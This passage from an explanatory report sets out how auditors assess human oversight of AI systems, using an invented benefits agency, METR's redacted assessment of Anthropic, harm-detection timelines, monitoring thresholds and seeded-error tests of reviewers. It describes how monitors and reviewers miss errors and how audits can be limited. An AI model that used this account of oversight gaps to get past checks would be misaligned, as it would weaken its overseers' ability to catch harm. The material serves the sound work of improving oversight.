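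A sample spread over the whole year would be much less likely to expose the fault. If the fault lasted eight weeks, it produced 400 wrongful suspensions among the year's 50,000 reviews, or 0.8%. A random sample of 59 from the full year would then contain none of them about 62% of the time. The auditor could correctly report a failure rate below 5% and never learn that the feed had broken. Taking separate samples from before and after each change to the model or its data is better. The recitals of the EU's platform rules contain similar guidance, under which auditors should consider changes to the service during the audited period when they choose a sample, and justify its size and method in the report.

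The arithmetic also depends on selecting files at random. Auditors may deliberately choose suspicious files, which is often the quickest way to find a problem, but the PCAOB doesn't allow them to project the results onto the other files. Similarly, 59 files taken from a single day for convenience are mainly evidence about that day.

Sometimes sampling is unnecessary. A weekly control happens only 52 times a year, so the auditor may as well check every instance. AS 1105 also suggests examining everything when the auditor can automate the procedure. At the invented agency, a short program could go through all 50,000 reviews and count how often caseworkers opened the separate record. (Using AI to read the logs raises problems of its own, which a later section covers.)

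Whatever the sample size, the result applies only to what the auditor checked. An auditor who looks for a signature on 59 files and finds 59 signatures can conclude that fewer than 5% of reviews lack a signature.

### Checklists and direct tests

Most of these techniques take more effort than a checklist, and auditors disagree about how much effort human oversight deserves. Langer and colleagues describe a continuum. At one end, an auditor checks items from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, such as whether overseers have had adequate training and have a stop button. At the other end, an auditor has overseers monitor a system for a set time and measures whether they detect bad outputs, step in when they need to and override the right decisions.

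Checklists are efficient, and auditors already use them for other kinds of product. But an organisation can satisfy every item while its oversight remains ineffective. Longer lists don't solve this, because someone could always add another item, such as the overseers' skills or the maximum length of a shift. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the checklist.

Empirical tests directly assess whether oversight works, but they are expensive. According to Langer and colleagues, they require people with a background in fields such as psychology or human-computer interaction. Findings from one workplace may not hold in another, and an organisation might have to repeat the tests after a software update or a change of staff. Broader questions, such as which kind of explanation best helps overseers, may need meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Langer and colleagues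 worry about placing an undue burden on the organisations that build and use AI systems.

They propose combining the two approaches, such as by starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test where the results aren't clear enough. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. The invented agency has trained its caseworkers, installed a stop button and collected a signature on every file, so its checklist results would not trigger a test. It would be safer to decide whether to test based on how much harm an undetected failure could do, and to test again after any major change to the model or its data. The EU's platform rules partly follow this approach. Their recitals call for a combination of methods especially where a company's internal controls are weak or inconclusive, but say that audits of algorithmic systems should include tests regardless.

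The cost objection is strongest against controlled experiments. Reperforming 59 closed reviews at 20 minutes each would take about 20 hours, and at the invented agency that would very probably have exposed the faulty feed. It would not show how caseworkers respond to a kind of error they haven't met before, which would take a controlled experiment and cost more. Langer and colleagues' position paper does not measure how often organisations pass a checklist while their overseers miss errors, so it is hard to say how much a checklist-only audit typically overlooks.

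### What auditors need access to

Auditors need the agency's files to reperform a review and a copy of the model to run tests on. The EU's platform rules are unusually specific about the access auditors must get. Before the audit starts, the company must give them a description of its internal controls, including the benchmarks it uses and all its present and past measurements. It must then give them access, without undue delay, to all the data they need, including personal data, and to its documents, IT systems, testing environments, staff and premises.

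The duty extends to subcontractors. If an outside firm ran the invented agency's data feed, for example, the firm's change log might be the only record of when the fault began. A contract that lets the agency's auditor see that log is much easier to negotiate before something goes wrong.

Companies that develop the most capable AI models usually grant auditors access through individual contracts. Brundage and colleagues say that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. They want auditors to have secure access to non-public information in proportion to the scope of the audit and the confidence it is meant to give. Their examples include the internals of models, training processes, records of how a company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Governance records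 and interviews probably matter most for an audit of human oversight, because an auditor could not learn from a model's internals whether a caseworker may overturn its recommendation.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit supports. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on the company's statements and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. The group recommends AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice in AI, as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the group's near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the group considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible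 for now.

So an auditor working at the lower levels should be careful about claims of good faith. If the invented agency's managers deliberately kept a second, private list of flags, the completeness checks might expose it, but a clean result would not prove that none existed.

Because companies have legitimate secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise information too sensitive to share directly. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid, because a small change can make a conclusion out of date within days. For instance, a favourable opinion on the invented agency's reviews should lapse when the agency changes its data feed.

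### Who pays the auditor

Auditors who have access may still not be independent, because the audited organisation often chooses and pays them, and a firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, use standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm, and observe a waiting period before moving between industry and audit jobs. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

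The EU's platform rules reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it, because the platform still selects its auditor. Platforms must check that the auditor is independent, and should pay particular attention to whether it also sells them other services, such as consultancy or help with designing internal controls. They may not use the contract to influence the auditor's methods or conclusions, and the contract must be included in an annex to the audit report.

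Another safeguard is to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. The PCAOB examines a selection of each large accounting firm's audits and reports those in which the firm gave its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence. Such inspection also takes continual effort. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calls the improvement in the largest firms' results between the 2024 and 2025 inspection cycles remarkable and questions whether to believe it, since either better audits or more lenient inspections could explain it.

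An auditor can also refuse payment. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, accepts no compensation for this work. But it still depends on companies' willingness to provide the model access and free usage it needs for its evaluations and research, as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have done.

### An assessment with most of its evidence redacted

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) give an example of what voluntary access can and can't achieve. In what they call the most extensive independent assessment to date, redactions removed most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped partway through.

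METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It is not an audit of human oversight, but its reviewers had to settle the same questions that oversight auditors face about what they could see and what they could publish.

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR analysed internal company data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the underlying estimate that benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR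 was confident that a faster increase in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to the use of AI.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but it says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. NDTV reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. Some of the uncertainty was unrelated to redaction, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and members of METR's team disagreed among themselves. Publishing all the evidence would have let outsiders join that debate, but it might not have settled it.

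Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its own findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had "redacted a lot", and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap. This reason is plausible, but outsiders can't judge whether each redaction was necessary without seeing the redacted text.

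Private access still affected the findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion paper, was based on a private version of the company's August report. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, says that Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two in the public version but conceded in the private one that it could plausibly be higher. METR (2026) had gone further in May, when it reviewed the company's February report using some non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

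Anthropic has also tried a review that had wide access but no independence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave one of its models access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check a draft risk report for omissions and excessive redaction. The review took 24 minutes and began with an acknowledgement of the conflict of interest. Such a check might catch an honest mistake, but readers who distrust the company have little reason to rely on it.

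The dropped check on computing power is a different problem from the redactions, because METR could not draw a conclusion from a test it never carried out. To handle changes of scope, the EU's platform rules require a written agreement at the start and disclosure of any later amendment in the auditor's report. The invented agency and its auditor could adopt the same rule and agree at the start what the agency may redact. Readers would lose almost nothing if the agency removed claimants' names. If it could also remove the number of wrongful suspensions, readers would have to rely on the auditor's judgment of how serious the problem was.

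## How do auditors measure whether harm was detected early?

To judge whether an organisation noticed harm early, an auditor dates each link in the chain from problem to fix and counts how many people came to harm between one date and the next. Suppose the invented benefits agency now stops its faulty model after 20 working days instead of eight weeks, and caseworkers still wrongly confirm ten suspensions a day. The auditor's timeline looks like this:

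| Working day | What happened | Record | Wrongful suspensions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The data feed changes | Supplier's change log | 0 |
| 3 | A claimant complains that her payment has stopped | Email to the complaints office | 30 |
| 8 | The monitoring tool raises a drift alert | Alert log | 80 |
| 15 | An analyst opens the alert and recognises the fault | Access log and case note | 150 |
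| 20 | The head of operations suspends the model | System log and payment records | 200 |

A drift alert is an automatic warning that a model's data or outputs no longer look the way they used to.

### Building the timeline from records

The auditor starts with records made at the time of the events and converts their timestamps to one time zone, because the supplier's log and the agency's email may use different ones. The auditor then interviews staff, who can explain gaps in the records. However, someone who knows how the fault ended may remember suspecting it sooner than they did.

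Two documents about the same incident show the difference between a running record and a later account. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public status log, gives the time of each announcement to the minute. By 18:40 UTC on 12 September, the company had announced there that it had identified the causes and deployed mitigations. But the date of the first user complaints, early August, comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which the company wrote afterwards. An auditor would want to see the complaints to check that date.

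Some dates will remain uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues propose an incident report template in which the reporter enters a start date, a detection date and an end date, and marks each as known, estimated or unknown. They point out that the European Commission's template includes the same three dates without formally defining them. An "end date" could mean the day staff fixed the system, the day the harm stopped or the day the organisation repaired the damage. For the invented agency, the auditor should record containment on day 20 and date the repayments separately.

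### The first signal and the first alert

Of the 200 people, 30 lost their payments before anyone complained. The other 170 lost theirs after the agency had received the first complaint, and the auditor can group them by what was delaying the agency's response when they lost their payments.

Fifty of the 170 people lost their payments between the complaint and the alert, when the complaints office had information that the team watching the model lacked. Another 70 lost theirs while the alert sat unopened, and the last 50 after the analyst had recognised the fault, while managers decided what to do. The agency could address the first delay by sending complaints about suspensions to the monitoring team, the second by putting someone on duty to open alerts, and the third by letting the analyst suspend the model without waiting for a manager.

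An auditor who counted only from the alert would miss the first 50 people. That method also makes an organisation with a slow monitor look better. If the tool had raised its alert on day 14 and the analyst had still opened it on day 15, the agency could have reported a response time of one day instead of seven, even though just as many people would have lost their payments.

Definitions of detection vary too. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, which includes a case study of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, measures time to detect from the start of the impact until the incident is visible to an operator. By that definition, the invented agency took eight days to detect the problem, because the alert was visible on day 8. Its detection lag, which runs until a responsible person recognises the problem, was 15 days. Both figures are correct, so an auditor comparing two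 organisations has to check which start and end events each one uses.

The agency's managers might object that the first complaint is obvious only in hindsight. If the agency receives about three complaints about suspensions on an ordinary day, one more on day 3 would hardly stand out. Anthropic had this difficulty in 2025, when its first user reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The growing frequency and persistence of the reports in late August led it to investigate.

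To address this objection, the auditor can add a second date, the first day a competent person with the available information should have recognised a problem. Perhaps by day 6 four claimants had complained that the agency's records listed an employer they had never worked for. The auditor could mix those four complaints with others from the same week and give them to caseworkers from another office who don't know what happened. If most of the caseworkers notice the pattern, day 6 is a fair date, and 140 of the wrongful suspensions came after it. The auditor can then report that the agency could have prevented between 140 and 170 of the 200 cases, depending on how seriously it should have taken a single complaint.

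### Dating the start of a problem

A change log is the most direct evidence of when the harm began, if somebody kept one. Otherwise the auditor can sort successful appeals by the date of the original suspension rather than the date of the appeal. At the invented agency, claimants would win these appeals over several months, but nearly all of the suspensions would date from day 0 or later. The auditor can also run the model on stored data from the surrounding days to see when its recommendations changed. If these methods give different dates, the auditor should report a range.

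Sometimes the start of the harm does not appear in any system log. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a largely automated Australian system that cancelled the payments of job seekers who repeatedly failed to meet requirements such as attending appointments. Until April 2022, officials had to reduce or cancel payments once they established that a person had persistently failed to meet the requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials a choice, which meant that they had to consider each person's circumstances. The software went on cancelling payments automatically, which was now unlawful. An auditor who looked only for changes to the system would not have found when the harm began.

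External lawyers raised the error in September 2023, about 17 months after it began, while they were advising the employment department on something else. The department took almost ten months to pause the cancellations, in July 2024. By then 964 people had lost their payments this way. Another 45 had their payments cancelled automatically under a related provision, and the department did not pause those cancellations until September 2024. An auditor who assumed that the July decision ended the problem would have missed these 45 cases.

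The first signal in this case came before the harm. In April 2021, while the department was drafting the new law, Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, asked for more detail about the removal of the word "must" and said a meeting to discuss its questions was "critically important". The department replied that it did not intend to change existing processes. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* quotes the Ombudsman as saying that advocacy groups had also consistently raised the risks of automating these decisions. These warnings were more general, so they are weaker evidence that the department should have spotted this error.

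### Why the average misleads

Organisations often summarise how quickly they notice problems as a mean time to detection, the average delay across all the incidents they know about. Suppose the invented agency had ten faults in a year and found nine of them after two days each and the tenth after 110 days. Its mean time to detection would be 12.8 days, which isn't close to any of the ten delays. The median would be two days, which is typical but hides the worst case. If nobody had found the tenth fault, the mean would have fallen to two days, even though the agency's oversight would have been worse.

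The Australian error would have had the same effect. Any average the department calculated at the end of 2022 would have left it out, because nobody knew about it yet. To correct for this, an auditor can ask an organisation to revise earlier years' figures whenever it discovers an old fault.

A few very long incidents can also make it hard to tell whether an organisation is getting faster. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report on site reliability engineering (keeping online services running), uses simulations to show that mean times to recover from incidents are poorly suited to making decisions or analysing trends. *Measuring Incident Duration* repeats the exercise with artificial incidents modelled on one company's outages. Half of these incidents last 70 minutes or less, but one in 20 lasts more than nine hours, which pulls the mean up to about 153 minutes.

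The simulation compares two groups of incidents, with those in one group 10% shorter on average. A standard statistical test detects this improvement only about 8% of the time with 100 incidents in each group, and about 96% of the time with 4,000 in each. A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years to collect those 8,000 incidents. The durations are times to resolve outages rather than to notice harm, but detection times with a similar tail would raise the same problem.

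*Measuring Incident Duration* still argues against abandoning such measurements. If the second group's incidents last half as long as the first's, 100 incidents in each group are enough to detect the difference about 98% of the time, and several organisations can pool their data to find smaller changes. Neither approach helps much at an agency with ten faults a year. Its auditor would learn more by reading all ten timelines, and could publish the median delay, the longest delay and the number of people harmed after the first signal in each case.

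A single average can also affect how staff record incidents. In a 2025 conference talk, de Vesine and Luck, of the software company Datadog, warned that mean recovery times and raw incident counts create perverse incentives when organisations use them to judge success. If managers at the invented agency received a bonus for a low mean time to detection, they could earn it by logging dozens of trivial faults that staff had noticed within an hour.

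### Finding the harm that monitoring missed

As with a list of flags, an auditor needs a separate source to find out what harm an organisation's records leave out. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) had such a source for hospitals, because an earlier review had independently identified cases of patient harm. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, inspectors checked whether the hospitals had recorded those cases. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, they started with 299 harm events among 770 patients, and hospitals supplied information on 266 of those events.

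The hospitals had missed 49%. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm and explained it as a known complication or side effect. In 16%, the event did not meet the hospital's criteria for reporting. Several hospitals required reports only when the result was serious injury or death. If the invented agency counted a wrongful suspension as harm only when the claimant had gone a month without money, its monitoring could seem excellent because it would leave out every shorter case.

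HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, an earlier audit, estimated that those systems captured 14% of harm. The later audit doesn't necessarily show that hospitals have improved, because it also counted events that hospitals captured through other kinds of surveillance.

For AI systems, user complaints and reports can be the separate source. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined hundreds of thousands of incidents from Microsoft's internal database, dating from June 2020 to February 2024. They selected incidents that involved generative AI services, such as hosted versions of OpenAI's GPT models, and were no longer open, then compared them with the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative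 AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. Automated monitors reported the rest.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how new the services were, since 45.9% were still in development or preview. Many of the services' monitors had also been adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Users often had to report poor or inappropriate answers themselves, because a model can return a bad answer without any technical error. When the invented agency's model fails, it likewise keeps producing recommendations at the usual speed, so a monitor that only checks whether the software is running would find nothing wrong.

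The database has no record of problems that nobody reported, so the 38.3% is not a miss rate. The study covers only one company and deals with service failures rather than harm to people. Its data end in February 2024, and monitors may have improved since. The study is still good evidence that an auditor should not treat a monitor's alerts as a complete list of problems.

An auditor could calculate the same percentage for the invented agency, but should check how the agency records who found each problem. If the drift alert opened the ticket, the monitor would be listed as the source, even though a claimant had complained five days earlier. It's safer to take every successful complaint and appeal, find the date of the original decision, and look for an earlier flag about the same fault.

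When automated monitors do detect a problem, their reports can be easier to act on than people's. At Microsoft, staff had to reassign 9.3% of the generative AI incidents reported by monitors to another team, compared with 14.3% of those reported by people. Engineers also dealt with the monitors' reports faster, partly because these often included diagnostic information and a link to a troubleshooting guide. A claimant can't be expected to know that her complaint concerns a data feed, so the agency needs someone who can recognise the connection.

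Not every victim complains to the organisation. Sidhu and colleagues note that when an incident's effects are spread widely, the organisations running the system may be unable to detect it themselves and may depend entirely on reports from the people affected. Those reports may arrive through the police or the press. For such harm, an auditor should check news coverage and advice charities' files as well as the complaints the organisation receives directly.

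### What good monitoring would include

In July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues published a set of monitoring guidelines based on standards, laws and earlier research. They group them under five principles, according to which monitoring should be continuous, well calibrated, traceable, attentive to impact and protective of privacy. Most of the guidelines suggest something that an auditor could check at the invented agency:

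| Guideline | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Set targets for mean time to detection in proportion to the risk, with rules for escalation when detection takes longer | Whether the agency had a target before the fault, and what happened when it missed it |
| Set tolerances for false alarms and missed problems, and count both | Whether the agency uses appeals to count missed problems, which by definition produce no alert |
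| Recalibrate monitors on a schedule and after major changes | Whether anyone adjusted the drift monitor when the feed changed, and recorded why |
| Combine automated signals with reports from people | Whether the complaint on day 3 reached the team watching the model |
| Reduce the number of alerts without hiding severe or new problems | Whether a filter held back an alert before day 8 |
| Keep time-stamped records that reveal tampering | Whether the auditor can date each event without relying on memory |

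Each organisation sets its own targets under the guidelines, so they do not make up for the lack of a legal deadline for detection. The first guideline also relies on an average, which has the problems described above. Sidhu and colleagues accept that harms without a clear start may take longer to detect, and they ask organisations to document it when they cannot date an event precisely.

Sidhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their principles can conflict. To connect a complaint to the model's recommendation, the agency has to keep records about an identifiable person, but under the privacy guidelines it should collect as little personal data as possible. Replacing names with codes would help, though someone might still be able to work out who the claimants are. The guidelines are a proposal, and Sidhu and colleagues do not test whether organisations that follow them find problems sooner.

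### How early is early enough?

How auditors measure early detection depends on how the harm develops. If it starts suddenly, as when the agency's data feed changes, an auditor can count the days from a definite date. Counting only the people affected would understate the harm caused by each day of delay. If the agency restored everyone's payments on the day it suspended the model, suspending it on day 20 would leave 200 people with a combined 2,100 working days without payment. Suspending it on day 10 would halve the number of people but cut the combined days to 550, about a quarter of the total, because the people affected first would also get their money back sooner. If the harm is irreversible, detection is early only if it comes before the first case.

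Gradual harm has no obvious start date. Suppose the agency's model drifts, and wrongful suspensions start at two a day and rise by one every month. If the agency tolerates up to five a day, the problem begins after four months, and staff who recognise it after six months took two months to detect it. If the agency tolerates only three a day, the problem begins after two months, and the same staff took four months. An organisation that sets its tolerance afterwards can therefore choose its detection lag. If the agency set no limit in advance, the auditor can instead count the extra wrongful suspensions that occurred before anybody acted.

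Harms that show up only in aggregate take time to detect, even with good monitoring. Gaube and colleagues give the example of checking whether an AI system treats groups fairly, which often takes days or weeks. Suppose that 6% of the invented agency's reviews for a minority group end in a wrongful suspension, against 4% for everyone else, and that the group makes up a tenth of the caseload. An 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard two-sided test at the 5% level would require about 1,190 cases from the minority group. The agency handles 20 cases from that group a day, so collecting enough would take about 60 working days, even if someone established the right answer in every case.

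A ten-day target would be unrealistic for a harm like this if the agency relied only on new cases. But the agency could first run the model on several years of old cases, and might then find the difference before anyone lost a payment. An auditor can reasonably ask why it didn't do this.

Detecting a problem sooner usually means more false alarms. One of Microsoft's monitors raises an alert when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. Chen and colleagues explain that a lower threshold or a shorter period would make the monitor more sensitive but could produce more false alarms, which take up engineers' time and delay work on real incidents. In their data, 11.0% of the monitors' alerts about generative AI services were false, compared with 3.8% for other services.

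The invented agency could set up an alert based on the daily number of complaints. On an ordinary day it receives an average of three complaints about suspensions, and the fault raises the average to six. If the daily numbers follow a Poisson distribution and the year has 250 working days, different thresholds would perform as follows once complaints have risen:

| Complaints in a day that trigger an alert | False alarms a year | Average time to an alert | Wrongful suspensions in that time |
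|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 1 | 6.5 days | 65 |
| 7 or more | 8 | 2.5 days | 25 |
| 5 or more | 46 | 1.4 days | 14 |

Lowering the threshold from nine complaints to seven would spare 40 people for each fault but add about seven false alarms a year. Lowering it further to five would spare only 11 more people and add another 38 false alarms a year. With one real fault a year, about one alert in 47 would then be genuine. The agency could still decide that protecting 11 families' income justifies the extra investigations if each takes an hour, but the threshold of seven looks better if each takes a week.

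An agency can also save time by opening alerts sooner, without making the monitor more sensitive. In the 20-day timeline, an accurate alert sat unopened for seven days while 70 people lost their payments. The agency could have opened it on the first of those days without causing any extra false alarms.

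## How do auditors find out what human reviewers miss?

An auditor who repeats closed reviews can find errors that caseworkers missed, but this is slow when errors are rare. If 2% of the invented agency's recommendations are wrong, the auditor would have to review about 3,000 files to find 60 errors. In a seeded error test, the auditor instead plants 60 wrong recommendations among ordinary cases and counts how many the caseworkers overturn.

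### Planting the errors

The planted errors should resemble ones the model makes, so the auditor begins with successful appeals, repair tickets and the supplier's list of known faults. In an experiment on how people check AI output, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) wrote false answers by hand but copied the kinds of mistake that language models had made on similar documents in an earlier project.

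At the invented agency, the auditor prepares 60 files containing errors. In 20, the model has added up a claimant's income wrongly, in 20 it has used the record of someone with the same name, and in 20 it has relied on a false employer entry like those from the faulty data feed. The auditor mixes these files with 240 correct recommendations, because a caseworker who overturned everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A few of the correct ones should look odd, as real cases sometimes do.

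Two experienced caseworkers from another office then decide each case separately, using payslips and identity documents and without seeing the model's recommendation. The auditor drops any case they disagree on and locks the answers away before the test starts. Otherwise managers could argue afterwards that every missed error was a matter of judgment. The audit report should mention that dropping disputed cases makes the test easier than real work.

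The test files go into the ordinary queue with normal dates and formatting, spread over several days and among all ten caseworkers taking part. Managers can tell staff that the agency runs such tests from time to time, as long as nobody can identify the planted files.

No real claimant should lose money because of the test. The auditor therefore builds the test files from closed cases with invented names, and the software stops decisions on them from reaching the payment system or triggering letters. The auditor should try this block on a few files first. Afterwards, the agency should remove the test files from its statistics and from any data it uses to retrain the model. It also needs extra staff during the test, because 300 files add a day and a half of reviews and real claimants would otherwise wait longer.

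Airport security has long used the same idea. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, and screeners have to respond when they notice it. The software then reveals that the weapon was fake. Missing it endangers nobody, because it exists only on the screen. Governments generally keep the detection rates confidential, so outsiders can copy the method more easily than they can learn from the results.

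### Reading the score

The invented agency's caseworkers overturn 39 of the 60 wrong recommendations and 12 of the 240 correct ones:

| Files in the test | Number | Overturned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income added up wrongly | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Record of someone with the same name | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| False employer entry | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All wrong recommendations | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| Correct recommendations | 240 | 12 | 5% |

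The catch rate is 65% (95% interval about 52 to 76%), so the miss rate is 35%. The interval would be wider if some caseworkers were much better than others, because files that the same person reviewed are not independent evidence.

The auditor shouldn't use these results to rank individuals. Each of the ten caseworkers saw only six seeded errors, and someone who caught three of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

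The 65% also depends on the mix of errors the auditor chose. If 80% of the model's real errors were false employer entries and the other two kinds made up 10% each, the same caseworkers would catch about 41%. An organisation that designs its own test could raise its score by planting more arithmetic mistakes, so the report should give the result for each kind of error.

The auditor can then use Gaube and colleagues' conditions for monitoring to work out why the caseworkers missed 14 false employer entries. If their screen drew on the faulty feed, they lacked the information to spot the errors. If the correct employer was on a second page that few of them opened, the agency could move it to the first. And if they saw two different employers and assumed the claimant had changed jobs, they may need training.

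### Separating skill from caution

A reviewer can raise their catch rate by overturning more outputs, whether right or wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to address this. The theory distinguishes sensitivity (how well people can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from response bias (how readily they report an error when they see some evidence of one).

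Each file gives the caseworker some evidence that the recommendation is wrong. Wrong recommendations give more of this evidence on average, but some give less than some correct ones do. The caseworker overturns a recommendation when the evidence passes a personal threshold. If the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and correct recommendations, the caseworker's sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations.

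Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas for sensitivity (*d′*) and for the threshold, or criterion (*c*):

*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −0.5 × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

*H* is the share of wrong recommendations that the caseworkers overturn, and *F* is the share of correct ones that they overturn. Z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. At the invented agency, Z(0.65) is 0.39 and Z(0.05) is −1.64, so *d′* is about 2.0 and *c* is about 0.6. With this many files, the 95% interval for *d′* is roughly 1.6 to 2.5. A *d′* of zero would mean that the caseworkers were guessing. The positive *c* means that they lean towards confirming the model's recommendations.

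Suppose a second office catches 83% of the errors and wrongly overturns 14% of the correct recommendations. Its *d′* is also about 2.0, so its caseworkers are no better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, but they need less evidence to overturn one. In 1,000 recommendations with 20 errors, they would catch three or four more errors than the first office and wrongly overturn 88 more correct recommendations. Whether the extra catches justify the extra overturns depends on how much each kind of mistake harms claimants and the agency, which is for the agency's managers or lawmakers to decide.

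A high threshold and low sensitivity need different remedies. A supervisor who criticises every overturn may have raised the threshold, and could lower it by stopping. Low sensitivity usually calls for better information, training or more time. The caseworkers' sensitivity to the seeded errors is about 2.9 for arithmetic, 2.3 for mistaken identity and only 1.1 for false employers.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker also apply the theory to unfair outputs, but point out that somebody first has to choose a standard of fairness. The auditor could plant pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's nationality but receive opposite recommendations. At least one recommendation in each pair is wrong if the chosen standard is that nationality should make no difference. A caseworker who saw only one file from a pair might be unable to notice the problem, so the test would suit somebody who compares cases.

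### Why the override rate proves little

Organisations often report their override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, as evidence that people are exercising judgment. Consider 1,000 recommendations with 20 errors. The caseworkers in the test would overturn 13 of the errors and 49 of the 980 correct recommendations, a total of 62. So could very different reviewers:

| Reviewer | Errors overturned (of 20) | Correct recommendations overturned (of 980) | Override rate |
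|---|---|---|---|
| The tested caseworkers | 13 | 49 | 6.2% |
| Someone who rejects 6.2% at random | About 1 | About 61 | 6.2% |
| Someone who catches every error | 20 | 42 | 6.2% |

The override rate also changes with the number of errors. During the test, when a fifth of the files were wrong, the same caseworkers overturned 17%. A low override rate may therefore mean that reviewers are inattentive or that the model is usually right, and an auditor can't tell which without knowing the correct answers.

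An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows that human reviewers may override an AI system often and still protect nobody. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some had no AI advice, others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

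The researchers warned participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. Even so, participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the model was biased. The 45% override rate does not by itself show careful review, because someone choosing between two applicants by coin toss would reject the advice about half the time. Overall, the professionals did not prevent the generic model's discrimination, and some overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. In later interviews and workshops, participants asked for better guidance on when to override.

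Override rates are still useful for spotting changes. If the invented agency's rate doubled in the week after a software update, someone should find out why. But if managers set a target for the rate, caseworkers could meet it by rejecting files at random.

### What people catch in experiments

Recent experiments help show which errors reviewers are likely to miss. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people in the United States check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant reviewed ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

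Participants corrected 82% of errors with garbled digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They corrected just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, although every screen showed those rules. In another table, the AI's figure was technically correct, but recognising this required knowing an accounting distinction, and only 21% of answers were right. A benefits caseworker might similarly notice a mistyped income but miss a misapplied rule.

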